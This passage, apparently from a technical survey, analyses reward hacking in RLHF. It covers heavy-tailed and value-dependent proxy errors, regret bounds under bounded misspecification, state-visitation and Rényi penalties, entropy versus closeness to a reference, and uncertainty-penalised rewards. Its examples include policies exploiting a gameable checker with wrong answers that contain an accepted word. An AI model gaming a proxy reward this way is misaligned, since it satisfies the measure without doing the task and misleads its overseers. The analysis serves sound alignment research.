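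Independence between the error and the true value V is a strong assumption, and it is not enough for the error to be unbiased. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error averages zero at every value of V but is large when V lies between −1 and 1 and absent elsewhere. A proxy score above 6 then almost always belongs to a mediocre reply with a large positive error, since a true value of 6 is about a million times rarer. The average true value never rises above 1, however strictly one selects on the proxy. (They give its limit as 0, but it is 1 because selection favours the top of the range.) They suggest that dependence between error and value explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though open reward models appear to have light tails.

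The catastrophic case cannot occur if rewards are bounded, such as a checker's 0 or 1, but ordinary reward hacking can still occur, as in the example with A and B. Bounding a reward can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its rewards were clipped, it would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

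They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 replies written by Llama-2-7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They then searched for inputs that Starling overrates. A policy that gave the best one they found in 1% of its replies would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in reward.

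These tests found no sign of the catastrophic case, but the evidence is indirect. They measured the tail of the proxy reward rather than the tail of the error, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

### Errors limited on every reply

At the other extreme, suppose the best available reward model is within ζ of the true reward on every reply. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the regret of a learner in this setting. In each round, the learner fits a reward model to past data, adds a bonus where it is uncertain, and samples a reply from the exponential formula for the target. Over T rounds, the gap of up to ζ adds at most a constant times Tζ²/β to the regret.

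A short calculation gives the same dependence for a policy that exactly optimises the penalised objective with a reward that is off by at most ζ. Its loss on the true penalised objective is at most ζ²/(2β), and also at most 2ζ, the bound that holds without a penalty. For ζ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the penalty lowers the bound from 0.02 to 0.0005. The penalty improves the bound only when β is above ζ/4, so it does not help at β = 0.001.

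This regret compares the learner with the best *penalised* policy, so it leaves out the true reward that both policies give up by staying near the reference. For an agent that acts over H steps, the error term in the bound grows as H³. Hong and colleagues note that their bounds need a limit on the error at every reply, and they leave heavy-tailed errors to future work.

### Penalising the states an agent visits

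Designers rarely know the largest error, but they may believe that the proxy tracks the true reward in familiar situations. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on this belief. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits, but may be wrong by any amount elsewhere. Hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

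Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let ρ be their correlation. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy can raise the average of that remainder by at most √χ², where χ² is the average squared relative change in the probability of each state and action. Therefore

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)] / ρ

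The example with A and B can also include C, a common wrong reply that both rewards score as 0. The base policy gives A and C about half the time each, and B one time in a million. The correlation between the two rewards is then 0.999998. If the new policy always gives A, χ² is 1 and the formula guarantees a true gain of 0.998 standard deviations. If it always gives B, χ² is about a million and the formula allows a loss of 1 standard deviation, which is the actual loss. As with the average error, a test sample without B would show no danger in either policy.

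KL penalties in RLHF compare the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. Suppose an agent acts for 100 steps, and the base policy opens a certain door at the first step in 1% of episodes. If a new policy always opens the door but otherwise acts identically, the KL divergence between the two policies' actions is 4.6 nats over the episode, or 0.046 per step. But the agent now spends 99% of its time in a room where the base policy spends about 1%, and the KL divergence between the states they visit is 4.5 nats. A penalty on the average change in actions would therefore be small, even though the agent is now mostly in a place where the proxy may be badly wrong. For a model writing a single reply, the KL divergence between whole replies already accounts for the final text, so the distinction matters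 mostly for agents.

The penalties were tested in four settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF. In traffic control, for example, average speed was the proxy for total commuting time. In all four settings, optimising the proxy alone left the true reward below the base policy's. In every setting, penalising changes in the states visited gave a higher true reward than penalising changes in actions. The χ² version was less sensitive to its coefficient than the KL version and often did better.

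Kwa and colleagues point out that a penalty on states does not fix the problem of heavy tails if it still uses KL divergence. A penalty that uses Rényi divergence can fix it for some heavy tails. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²), and it is 4.6 nats in every row of the heavy-tail table, while KL divergence falls towards zero. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the expected proxy reward finite for a class of heavy tails that includes tails that fall like e^(−√t) but excludes the 1/t² tail in the table. In the paper's experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, Rényi penalties kept proxy and true reward closer together than KL penalties did.

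### Variety or closeness

When the reference makes n outputs equally likely, a policy's KL divergence from it equals ln n minus the policy's entropy. A more random policy is then also closer to the reference, so the theorem can't show whether randomness or closeness protects it. With an uneven reference, a more random policy can be farther away. Suppose the reference gives one reply 90% of the time and 100 others 0.1% each. At β = 0.1, the cut is 0.01 for a policy that always gives the common reply and 0.23 for one that spreads evenly over the 100 rare replies, although the second policy is far more random.

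The theorem therefore supports staying close to the reference, and supports variety only where the reference is varied. An entropy bonus implies a uniform reference. Xiao and colleagues' plain preference matching produced unreadable output, which suggests that staying close to a uniform reference is of little use to a language model.

Variety also does not protect against an error that the outputs share. With Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic checker, a policy could spread evenly over 1,000 wrong replies that all contain the accepted word. It would have an entropy of 6.9 nats and a true reward of zero. Reversing an ordinary collapse does not add much protection either. If the reference policy gave two correct answers equally often and the trained policy gives only one, the opponent's cut is β ln 2, which is 0.07 at β = 0.1 and 0.0007 at β = 0.001.

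Variety alone does help if the environment changes after training, as in the tests with the puck and the peg, or if someone can try again after a failure. Eysenbach and Levine analyse a policy that keeps guessing until it hits an unknown target, without remembering its earlier guesses. If the target is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, a policy that always guesses A never succeeds when the target is B. The policy needs the fewest guesses on average, 1.6, when it guesses in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which means guessing A 75% of the time. This resembles sampling a model many times and checking each answer. The check has to be better than the flawed reward, or the extra samples only create more chances to accept a wrong answer.

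Evidence is mixed on whether staying close to the starting model helps in practice. In the RLHF experiments of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most unregularised runs improved only modestly on the starting model. Runs with a KL penalty did fairly well, but runs that penalised the gradient instead did better. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a KL penalty did no more for true reward than stopping early. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as "a last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage without fixing the proxy reward.

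A more direct approach is to lower the reward where it is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a reward model that gives each reply a range of possible rewards instead of one score. Allowing an opponent to shift that range, at a cost measured by KL divergence, gives the reply an effective reward of

−β ln E[e^(−r/β)]

where the average is over the possible rewards. For large β this is close to the mean reward minus the variance divided by 2β, and for very small β it approaches the lowest possible reward. At β = 1, a reply that certainly earns 0.5 keeps that reward, while one that is equally likely to earn 0 or 1 gets 0.38.

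The ordinary KL penalty would treat these two replies alike if they were equally likely under the reference policy, and it discourages a rare reply even if its reward is certain. The uncertainty-based reward discourages only the reply whose reward is uncertain. But it requires a reward model that can estimate its own uncertainty, which standard reward models can't do, and it doesn't protect against the reward model's confident errors.
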